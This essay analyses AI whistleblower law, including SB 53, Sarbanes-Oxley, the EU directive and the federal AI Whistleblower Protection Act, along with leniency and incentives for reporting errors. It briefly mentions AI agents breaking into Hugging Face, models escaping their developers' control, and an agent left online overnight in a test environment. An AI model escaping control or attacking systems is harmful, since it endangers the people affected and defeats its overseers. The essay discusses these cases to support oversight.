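An oath avoids these problems because it excludes nobody. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that people could lose control of AI. Suskind is a surgeon at the University of Chicago and offers her wording as a starting point for people who know the field better. Engineers would promise to improve human life, to treat the people behind their data with dignity, to build nothing designed to deceive, and not to "create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed".

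Employees lack the authority to keep some of these promises. Suskind's engineers would promise to be open about the sources of their training data, which many companies treat as a trade secret. Other promises are too vague to settle an argument. Under the oath, the engineer with the unfinished dose tests must ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks, but she does not have to refuse if she dislikes the answer. A clearer promise, such as never to sign for a test she knows nobody ran, would be more useful to her and easier for colleagues to hold her to.

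Choi notes that professional ethics have no binding legal force outside designated professions such as law and medicine. If courts treated AI engineers as professionals, an oath that most of them had taken and followed could become evidence of their customs. Until then, a company could give the oath some force by writing it into employment contracts, along with a right to refuse work that breaks it. An engineer who lost her job for keeping an oath that her employer had not adopted would have to rely on other protections.

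## Legal protection for employees who report AI risks

An engineer may lose her job for refusing to approve a launch that had no safety testing, and a colleague may lose theirs for telling the state attorney general about the missing tests. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for certain reports, known as protected disclosures. People who face such punishment, known as retaliation, can seek compensation.

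The United States has no general federal law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, describes separate federal statutes for railroads, food companies and some other industries, with state laws and court decisions covering some of the rest. For most engineers at frontier labs, California law matters most because most of the labs are headquartered there.

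### What decides whether a report is protected

Suppose a tester at a California lab finds that a new model, after a little extra prompting, gives expert help with making a biological weapon. The lab decides to release it anyway. She tells the California attorney general, and two weeks later the lab dismisses her in a round of job cuts.

Her claim depends first on her employment status and job duties. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees but not contractors, whom labs often hire to look for weaknesses in their models, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, separately protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could limit this protection to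 part of a lab's safety team or extend it to everyone who works on information security. The tester would probably qualify either way.

Her protection also depends on what she reported and whom she told. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, she may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate. None of the American laws in the table below would clearly protect her if she had gone to a newspaper.

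An employee who reports that a model gave dangerous instructions keeps her protection even if later tests show that the instructions would not have worked, as long as her belief was reasonable. SB 53 also requires large labs to set up an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

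To win, the tester has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the two-week gap would help her. The lab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Sarbanes-Oxley cases follow the same rules, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that the employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

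| Law | Who | What they may report | To whom | State of mind | What they must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Securities, shareholder, bank, mail or wire fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Federal agency, Congress, supervisor or internal investigator | Reasonable belief | The report contributed to the punishment | Job back, back pay, legal costs |
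| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Breach of any federal, state or local law | Public agency, supervisor or internal investigator | Reasonable cause to believe | The same | Damages, court orders, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Frontier lab employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authority, supervisor or covered colleague who can investigate | Reasonable cause to believe | The same | Labor Code remedies, court orders, lawyers' fees |
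| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, applicants | Breach of the AI Act | Internal channel or public authority; the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds to believe it true | They reported and then suffered harm | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breach of federal law; failure to respond to a serious danger; security lapses | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, supervisor or internal investigator | Reasonable belief | The report contributed to the punishment | Job back, double back pay, damages |

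Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not originally make clear whether it covered subsidiaries of listed companies. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the section also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. It still does little for employees of AI labs that are not publicly traded. Even at a listed company, it protects AI staff only if they report fraud or a breach of SEC rules (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*).

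The European directive covers the widest range of people and gives them the broadest procedural protections. The AI Act extended it in August 2026 to cover reports of breaches of the Act. If an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify its actions. The directive also protects relatives who work in the same field. A similar rule would matter around San Francisco, where LawAI notes that both spouses often work in AI. An employee may also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger.

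### Dangers that break no law

Most of these statutes protect people who report violations of the law. Before SB 53, the tester who found the weapons problem would have had no protection under California's statute unless the release violated a law or regulation. LawAI considered this the most important gap in existing law and used a case like hers to argue for reform. The same gap led 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish an open letter in June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help them because many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

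SB 53 closes only part of the gap. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

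If an employee had foreseen the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and had warned the attorney general, the law would have protected her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the attack could injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the three things the law lists. If a person had directed the agents, the attack would not have been on the list, however large the damage. LawAI and Gantt, a Harvard law student, give other examples of harms outside the law. LawAI's is a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and Gantt's is chatbots that contribute to psychotic episodes in their users.

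The medical chatbot whose makers skipped a third of its safety tests would not qualify under SB 53 either, because wrong advice on drug doses is not one of the three things. An engineer who reported it would have to identify a law that had been broken. If the chatbot needed FDA clearance and did not have it, she could rely on section 1102.5. If it did not need clearance, she might have no protection, although the danger to patients would be the same.

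SB 53 also helps employees by requiring large labs to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a lab promises to run a particular weapons test and doesn't, it breaks the law, and any employee in California can report the violation under section 1102.5 without having to show how many people the model might hurt. However, a lab can reduce what its staff are able to report by promising less.

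Lawmakers have some reason to protect reports of lawbreaking rather than reports of danger. Honest engineers can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, and a law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let a lab obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. It might also protect someone who published details of a dangerous capability that criminals could use. But a law can avoid both disclosure problems by protecting only reports made to the government or inside the company. Illinois already protects employees in any industry who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and New York has a similar rule. Federal employees have had similar protection for decades.

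### Contracts that keep people quiet

A company can weaken a whistleblower law by having employees sign contracts that appear to forbid what the law allows. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose equity they had already earned. According to LawAI, the terms would have barred them for life from criticizing the company, even on the basis of public facts.

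Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign the company's terms, although about $1.7 million in equity was at stake, according to Gantt. After press coverage, OpenAI apologized and promised to remove the terms. Whistleblowers also wrote to the SEC, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to seek approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward, according to Luskin in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

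A clause can deter employees from speaking even if a court would not enforce it. Suppose an employee with $1.7 million in equity thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would uphold the clause. Her expected loss from speaking is $170,000, before she pays a lawyer. She may also not know that the odds are in her favor. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know that they are.

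Lawmakers can let a court refuse to enforce a clause that keeps employees from reporting, or they can penalize the company for writing it. The second approach helps people who have not yet decided whether to speak. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, whether or not the attempt silences anybody. The commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Companies still write such clauses, which suggests that the chance of a penalty is too low or that many lawyers copy old contracts without thinking. SB 53 takes the same approach by forbidding frontier labs to "make" or "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. The law's other penalties do not apply to this ban, and the Labor Code fine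 is only $10,000.

Trade-secret law is a second obstacle, and it applies even if every contract is void. The test results that prove a danger are often trade secrets, and an employee who wrongfully discloses them can be sued or prosecuted. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity therefore doesn't cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. A new statute could extend it to protected reports of danger.

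### The federal bill and its proposed amendments

U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees who report an AI-related breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The engineer who worried about the medical chatbot would have a much better claim under this bill than under SB 53.

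Congress has not passed the bill. Both versions went to committees the day they were introduced, and Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* describes both as still pending. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader discussion draft from the same month, also has a part on whistleblowers.

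The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate voted against bringing its own to the floor. By September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct. Congress was still working on it on December 3, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). As of early December, American AI workers therefore have no federal whistleblower law of their own.

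In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, published proposed amendments to the bill (Gitau et al.). One of the most important would cover outside evaluators. Researchers at independent organizations test models for labs before release, often in unpaid partnerships, and may see a lab publish only the favorable results. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would not stop a lab from cutting off an unpaid evaluator's access for reporting the lab. The amendment would protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system or to safety information under a written agreement, and would ban retaliation by any company that can influence the person's work through a contract.

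Congress already protects employees of federal contractors for similar reasons. Retaliation would be harder to prove, though, because a lab could decline to renew a partnership and cite the cost. The change would also not protect researchers who test public products on their own initiative, even though a lab can suspend their accounts under its terms of service.

Gitau and colleagues would also delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that employees would be protected for reporting a danger alone. As the bill stands, a lab that received the tester's warning and added one line to its user guide could argue that it had responded appropriately and that she therefore had no protection. The amendments would also protect reports of breaches of state AI laws, because those laws contain most of the rules on frontier AI. They would protect an employee who refuses an order she reasonably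 believes to be illegal, though an engineer told to skip a test could rely on this only if some law required the test.

Several amendments address the particular ways a lab can hurt its staff. Anthropic engineers report median pay of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer who earned that much, half of it in shares, were out of work for a year and a court counted only her salary, double back pay would come to $557,000, the same amount she would have earned in her job. Courts disagree about whether unvested shares count, so Gitau and colleagues would require the calculation to include equity. Workers on visas can lose their right to live in the country along with their job, so the amendments would let them stay for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending.

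The amendments would also make retaliation claims easier to win. If an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer disproved it, as California law already does. Timing often raises suspicion without proving retaliation. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive for alleged discrimination, which she denies, weeks after she had objected to a launch. Under the amendments, a court could keep an employee in their job while the case continued. Employees who had tried the official channels without result could go public, under conditions similar to the European ones.

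The last group of amendments would punish those who retaliate. The bill as introduced makes the employer compensate the whistleblower but imposes no fine. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to $10,000 per violation for an individual and up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for a company, or $100 million for a lab with $10 billion in revenue. A manager who knowingly and willfully retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Most AI whistleblowers would disclose such a danger, so the five-year maximum would apply in most cases.

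Federal law allows up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gives truthful information about a federal crime to a law enforcement officer, but it does not cover reports to other bodies or reports of dangers that are legal. Gitau and colleagues expect the criminal penalty to work mainly as a threat, with few prosecutions. Nagin's evidence that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity gives some reason to doubt that the threat would work. The fine on the company, which a labor official could impose without proving criminal intent, would probably deter more retaliation.

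### Whether protection and rewards work

Employees are among the best sources of information about corporate wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Journalists and industry regulators also exposed many.

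In one study, 82% of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees did not expose a larger share of frauds after Sarbanes-Oxley gave them protection in 2002, though the study covers only the law's first two years.

The early record of section 806 suggests why. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, examined more than 700 decisions from the section's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases at the first stage and 6.5% of the appeals to a judge. Some of the losing complaints were presumably weak, and others failed because of the problem with subsidiaries. Even so, a lawyer in 2005 would have told an employee that her chances were poor, despite the protection in the statute.

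Rewards appear to encourage reporting more than legal protection does. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and his coauthors compared health care, where the government pays many of the bills and these suits are common, with industries where such suits were not available. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in the others. The reward may not explain the whole gap, because billing records also make fraud easier to prove in health care.

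Luskin writes that whistleblower tips accounted for about 70% of the money the federal government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. That figure does not measure how much of the money the government would have found without the tips. Leder-Luis (2023) comes closer to measuring the effect in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, by comparing Medicare spending on treatments that whistleblowers' lawsuits had challenged with spending on similar treatments. Suits that recovered $1.9 billion saved about $18.9 billion more over the next five years, because other doctors and hospitals also stopped billing improperly.

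Reports also seem to change the behavior of the companies they concern, even without a reward for the employee. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compares companies whose employees had complained to the Labor Department under section 806 with similar companies. After a complaint, companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. The comparison cannot fully exclude the possibility that employees complained when their companies were at their worst and would have improved anyway.

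All of this evidence concerns money, and nobody has measured how whistleblower protection affects AI safety. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general to publish anonymized information about reports from covered employees every year, starting in January 2027.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. Whistleblower rewards are usually a share of a fine or recovery, which would suit AI safety badly because a danger that breaks no law leads to neither. Even a breach of SB 53 can cost a lab at most $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000, far less than the equity that Kokotajlo risked. Such a reward also grows with the harm, which gives an employee a reason to wait, even though a warning is most valuable before release. Gitau and colleagues suggest that an employee who suffers retaliation could receive all her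 unvested company shares at once. This would compensate her for what she lost even if the lab were never fined.

### The employee who took part

The person who knows most about misuse often took part in it. Suppose a manager at a large frontier lab asks a release engineer to delete three failed weapons tests from a safety report the lab is about to publish. She deletes them, the lab releases the model, and a month later she reports the deletion to the attorney general.

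SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, so California law protects the employee's report of one, but not her deletion. The lab may dismiss her if it can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for the deletion alone. It will struggle to prove that if it keeps the manager who ordered the deletion, but if it dismisses them both, she will probably lose. The airline whistleblower statute is stricter because it excludes employees who deliberately cause a violation without the employer's direction. The federal AI bill borrows that statute's procedure but not this exclusion.

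Other branches of law offer participants more than this.

| Rule | What a participant can get | Who gets less or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | A share of the recovery | A smaller share for someone who planned and initiated the fraud; nothing after a conviction for taking part |
| SEC whistleblower program | 10% to 30% of the money collected in larger cases | Less for culpable participants; nothing after a related conviction |
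| IRS whistleblower program | A share of the tax collected | A smaller share for someone who planned and initiated the scheme; nothing after a conviction for that role |
| Justice Department's leniency policy for individuals in price-fixing cases | No criminal charge | Leaders, and anyone who comes forward after the department has heard about the cartel |
| Justice Department's 2024 pilot program on certain corporate crimes | An agreement not to prosecute | Chief executives, finance chiefs and leaders of the scheme |

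Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS, was both punished and rewarded after he told American authorities how the Swiss bank helped its clients evade tax. UBS paid $780 million in 2009. Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiracy for helping a billionaire client hide money, which prosecutors said he had not been open about, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In 2012 the tax authority paid him $104 million, though his conviction would have disqualified him from an award under the SEC's rules. Hearing only about the prison sentence would discourage employees from reporting, while hearing only about the award might lead them to think that taking part in wrongdoing is profitable.

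To persuade the release engineer to report the deletion, leniency might have to reduce her penalty by more than 80%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone discovers the deletion, and that dismissal would cost her $150,000. Her expected loss if she keeps quiet is $30,000, but if she reports it and is certain to be dismissed, she loses the full $150,000. Even if the penalty were halved for people who come forward, she would still lose $75,000 by reporting.

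Now suppose that a colleague helped her, and she thinks there is an even chance that he will report it first. The chance that the deletion comes to light rises to 60%, and keeping quiet costs her $90,000 on average. Reducing her penalty by more than 40% is now enough to make reporting the better choice. The price-fixing policy works the same way. Only the first participant to confess can be sure of immunity, so each has to worry that another will confess first. The economist Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that the number of cartels the Justice Department discovered rose after it strengthened its policy for companies in 1993 and then fell below the earlier level, which suggests that fewer companies were forming them. The method should suit AI misuse that needs several people, such as altering test results, but it does nothing about someone who acts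 alone.

Leniency also weakens the threat of sanctions. If the data scientist who sold his bank's fraud-detection model for $20,000 could confess the next day and keep both his job and the money, he would have little to lose by selling it. A sensible rule would make him give up the money and deny him leniency if the harm was already done. It would also exclude managers who ordered the misuse, as the 2024 pilot excludes chief executives, so the release engineer's manager could not escape sanctions by reporting her first.

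A prosecutor who agrees not to charge an engineer cannot stop her lab from dismissing her. A lab could partly close this gap by promising in writing not to dismiss employees who report their own part in a safety violation before the model's release, provided they did not order the violation and give up any bonus they earned from it. The promise would cost the lab little in most years, and a court could treat it as part of the employment contract.

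## How the threat of punishment changes what employees report

A lab or hospital learns about many mistakes only if someone reports them, and the person who made the mistake is often the first to know. Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab builds a sealed test environment for an AI agent but forgets to disconnect it from the internet. She notices the next morning, after the agent has run all night, and nothing seems to have gone wrong. She could close the connection and keep quiet, but the lab would want to know, because the agent may have done something she can't see and a colleague could make the same mistake.

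### What the engineer stands to lose

Suppose an employee who has misused AI thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will find out, and that she would then lose her job and $150,000 in pay. Keeping quiet costs her $15,000 on average. She is better off reporting the misuse if the penalty for an honest report is retraining and an awkward meeting, which she would pay $3,000 to avoid, but not if it is a lost bonus of $20,000.

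In general, an employee who thinks only of her own losses reports a mistake when

*penalty for a reported mistake < chance of discovery × penalty for a concealed one.*

The lab can change the chance of discovery, the penalty for concealment or the penalty for reporting. If better network logs raised the chance of discovery to 40%, the limit would rise from $15,000 to $60,000, and she would report even if she lost her bonus. Doubling the penalty for concealment would raise the limit to $30,000. But if the lab dismissed everyone who left a connection open, whether or not they reported it, she would lose less by keeping quiet, like the release engineer who deleted the failed weapons tests.

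She also has to believe the lab. Suppose it promises not to punish employees for honest reports, but she suspects it might dismiss her anyway. She will keep quiet if she thinks the chance of it breaking that promise is above 10%. Seeing one colleague lose his job after an honest report could be enough to convince her that it is.

Many people would report anyway, out of conscience or worry about what the agent did overnight. If the engineer would pay $10,000 for a clear conscience, her limit rises to $25,000. The formula is therefore better at predicting whether a policy will encourage or discourage reports than how many people will report.

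### A friend and a manager

Now suppose a teammate spots the open connection. If he reports it, the engineer's chance of losing $150,000 rises from 10% to 100%, which costs her $135,000 on average. If he cares about her losses a tenth as much as his own, reporting is as bad for him as losing $13,500. If he keeps quiet, and there is a 5% chance that the lab later finds out he knew and penalizes him $60,000, his silence costs him $3,000 on average, so he doesn't report it.

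Whistleblower law does not change his choice, because he is not afraid of retaliation, but a lighter penalty for the engineer would. If any reported mistake cost her only $3,000, no matter who reported it, his report would help her by cutting her expected loss from $15,000 to $3,000. If the leniency covered only people who report themselves, he could still urge her to report the mistake before he does.

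Now suppose the engineer does tell her team leader, who is supposed to pass the report upward. Passing it on would delay the launch and cost him a $30,000 bonus. If he ignores it, he has a 20% chance of being caught and losing $100,000, an average loss of $20,000, so he ignores it. If she had filed the report in a system that he could not edit, and a compliance officer had to reply to her, his chance of being caught might be 60%. Ignoring the report would then cost him $60,000 on average, so he would pass it on.

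Long chains of command make underreporting worse. If reports must go through three managers and each passes on four in five, only about half reach the top. A direct line to a board committee would avoid that loss.

### Hospitals and the Vaught case

The number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it depends on both how many mistakes people make and how many they admit. Amy Edmondson discovered this when she studied eight units in two hospitals in the 1990s. She expected better-led teams to make fewer drug errors, but the units whose nurses rated their managers more highly had higher recorded error rates. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she argued that nurses in those units were more willing to admit and discuss errors. A researcher who did not know the error rates observed the units and ranked them by openness, and his ranking closely matched the recorded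 rates.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knows how many errors each one actually made. But if Edmondson is right, a lab that cuts the bonuses of the team with the most incident reports may be punishing the team that is most honest about its mistakes.

American nurses have a more recent reason not to report errors. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at a hospital in Nashville, Tennessee, overrode a safeguard on a drug-dispensing cabinet and took out a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. Her patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, died. Vaught promptly reported the error, as the hospital required, and the hospital fired her eight days later (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024, *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*).

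The hospital was less open and, according to Relias Media's *Nurse’s Criminal Conviction Could Chill Safety Investigations*, did not at first tell the county medical examiner about the error. Federal inspectors investigated only after an anonymous tip in 2018, and prosecutors then charged Vaught. The state nursing board revoked her licence. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of abusing an impaired adult, and in May a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Prosecutors had alleged ten errors, including missing a warning that the drug was a paralyzing agent.

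Many nurses predicted that their colleagues would stop reporting errors. "We will not report errors for fear of going to jail," a California nurse with 22 years of experience told Fortune (2022). Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought publicity about the case might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some said they had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. The case also made some more cautious in ways that could hurt patients, such as refusing a doctor's spoken order and waiting for a written one.

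Eight volunteers from one hospital cannot show what nurses across the country did. Nurses were also afraid to report errors long before the verdict. After a publicized fatal error in Washington State in 2010, half the nurses in a union survey thought an error would count against them, and nearly a third were hesitant to report one. *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* reports similar fears among 408 nurses surveyed in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. About 53% agreed that they would rather not report a drug error than take the blame for it, and more than 60% thought they could lose their registration if they reported one.

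The verdict may have made reporting more frightening for American nurses without making it much rarer. If they had largely stopped reporting, the total number of reports should have fallen, but Pennsylvania's patient-safety database, the largest in the country, shows no such drop. According to Jones, who directs data science at the agency that runs it, hospitals and clinics filed more than 4.7 million reports from 2004 to the end of 2023. The total passed 5.3 million in 2025, which is roughly 300,000 reports a year over the last two years, up from an average of about 235,000 before. However, the total covers every sort of safety event, so it could rise even if nurses were hiding more of their own serious errors.

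### Pilots who report to NASA

American aviation has the best-known system for getting people to admit mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, began a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. It soon decided the program would work better if someone else received the reports, and that August it arranged for NASA to do so.

A pilot sends NASA a written account of what went wrong. NASA time-stamps the part of the form that identifies her and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It then removes details that could identify anyone and analyzes the report for safety lessons. The FAA promises not to ask for the original and may not use it in an enforcement case. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

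The FAA may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from radar records. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence if she meets all these conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
3. No FAA enforcement action has found that she committed a violation in the previous five years.
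4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake. There is a 10% chance that the FAA will notice, and a suspension would cost her $20,000. If she says nothing, her expected loss is $2,000. If she reports the mistake to NASA, her expected loss is close to zero, because the report cannot alert the FAA and protects her if the FAA finds out anyway. She only has to take the time to fill in a form. An engineer at an AI lab who makes a mistake faces a harder choice, because reporting it would tell the employer about something it might never have discovered.

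The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA asks people not to report them through the system, and it forwards any such reports to the authorities with the names attached. A pilot whose mistake killed a passenger would therefore be no better protected than Vaught was. The system mainly collects near misses, which at an AI lab would include an agent that had internet access all night and did nothing with it.

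Evidence that the immunity increases reporting is mostly circumstantial. The FAA's own attempt at a reporting program achieved little before NASA took over, and the program has lasted half a century, but there is no comparable group of pilots without immunity. Nobody can say how much of the improvement in air safety since 1975 came from the reports, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved.

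### Companies that receive more reports

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that companies whose employees made more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. The study used nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, obtained from a firm that runs reporting systems. A large number of reports therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company has many problems.

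In a passage quoted by Internal Auditor, Welch and Stubben also list fast growth, weak governance, weak internal controls and signs of manipulated earnings as traits of the companies that use their reporting systems least. Frontier labs are growing very fast, so they may be at risk of getting too few reports.

A well-run company may get more reports and fewer lawsuits because its managers are good, so the comparison does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view, which many executives seem to hold, that a low count is a good sign. In a 2018 article for NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, Stubben and Welch wrote that many leadership teams had told their compliance officers they wanted zero reports. A company can easily achieve that by never telling employees about the system. Stubben and Welch also cited a 2014 survey in which nearly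 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

### Just culture

Just culture is a policy meant to keep employees reporting problems without excusing everything they do. PSNet's *Nurses* (2022), a summary on an American patient-safety website, describes it as a shift from blaming individuals toward finding out what went wrong in the system. Many hospitals use a version popularized by the engineer David Marx, in which managers sort behavior into three categories and punish only recklessness.

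| Category | What the person was thinking | Usual response | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | She meant to do the right thing and slipped | Console her and fix whatever made the slip easy | A nurse pastes a patient's notes into a public chatbot because its window looks just like the hospital's approved one |
| Risky habit | He no longer notices the risk, or thinks the shortcut is justified | Coach him and remove the reason for the shortcut | A doctor signs AI-written discharge summaries unread, because the first hundred were right and his colleagues do the same |
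| Recklessness | She knows the risk is serious and unjustified, and takes it | Discipline | A technician with a long queue switches off the lock that keeps an untested system from reading children's scans |

These categories depend on the employee's choice, not the result. If the doctor's hundred-and-first summary leaves out an allergy and a patient dies, his behavior is still a risky habit, as it was when the summaries were right. Managers and juries find this hard to accept after a death. Likewise, the technician is reckless even if every scan turns out to be correct.

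A risky habit becomes reckless if it continues after a warning, so the doctor can expect discipline if the hospital tells him to read every summary and he keeps signing them unread. The engineer's forgotten connection looks like an honest error, but it would be closer to a risky habit if she had stopped using the checklist months ago because it was tedious.

The Vaught case shows how much the judgment of an error depends on who is judging. Nurses told Dekeseredy and colleagues that they override dispensing cabinets every day because emergencies leave no time for the safeguards, which makes her override look like a risky habit common to the profession. Prosecutors pointed to the warnings she missed. A hospital can ask whether other competent nurses would have done the same under the same pressure. If they would have, punishing one nurse does not remove the cause.

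Judges who fine lawyers for citing invented cases are stricter than a just culture approach would be. Most of those lawyers had a risky habit, and an employer following just culture would have coached them the first time. Judges have reason to be less forgiving, because the harm falls on opponents and courts, which cannot retrain a law firm's staff.

### Employees who hide their use of AI

To report an AI mistake, an employee has to admit that she used AI, which her employer may have forbidden. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024 to January 2025. According to TechInformed, 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work, and nearly half admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial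 intelligence* (2025), the survey report, states that more than half said they had hidden their use of AI.

"If employers prohibit Gen AI, people hide what they're doing," Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, told HR Grapevine (2025). She also described pressure to use the tools just to keep up, and a temptation to continue once people see the benefits. Her explanation is plausible, but the survey's headline figures do not compare employers that ban AI with those that allow it, so they do not test it. Some people may hide their AI use to take credit for the work.

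A ban can lead an employee to hide a mistake that she would otherwise have reported. Suppose a nurse uses a public chatbot to convert a drug dose and later realizes that the answer was wrong. The mistake alone would bring a warning, which she would pay $5,000 to avoid. If she faces the same odds as the engineer, she would report the mistake as long as doing so cost her less than $15,000, so the warning would not deter her. But if the hospital suspends anyone who uses a public chatbot, at a cost to her of $20,000, reporting the mistake costs her $25,000 and she keeps quiet. The hospital then never learns that its staff are getting wrong doses from a chatbot. It could avoid this by waiving the penalty for using the chatbot when an employee reports an error, or by giving nurses an approved tool that converts doses correctly.

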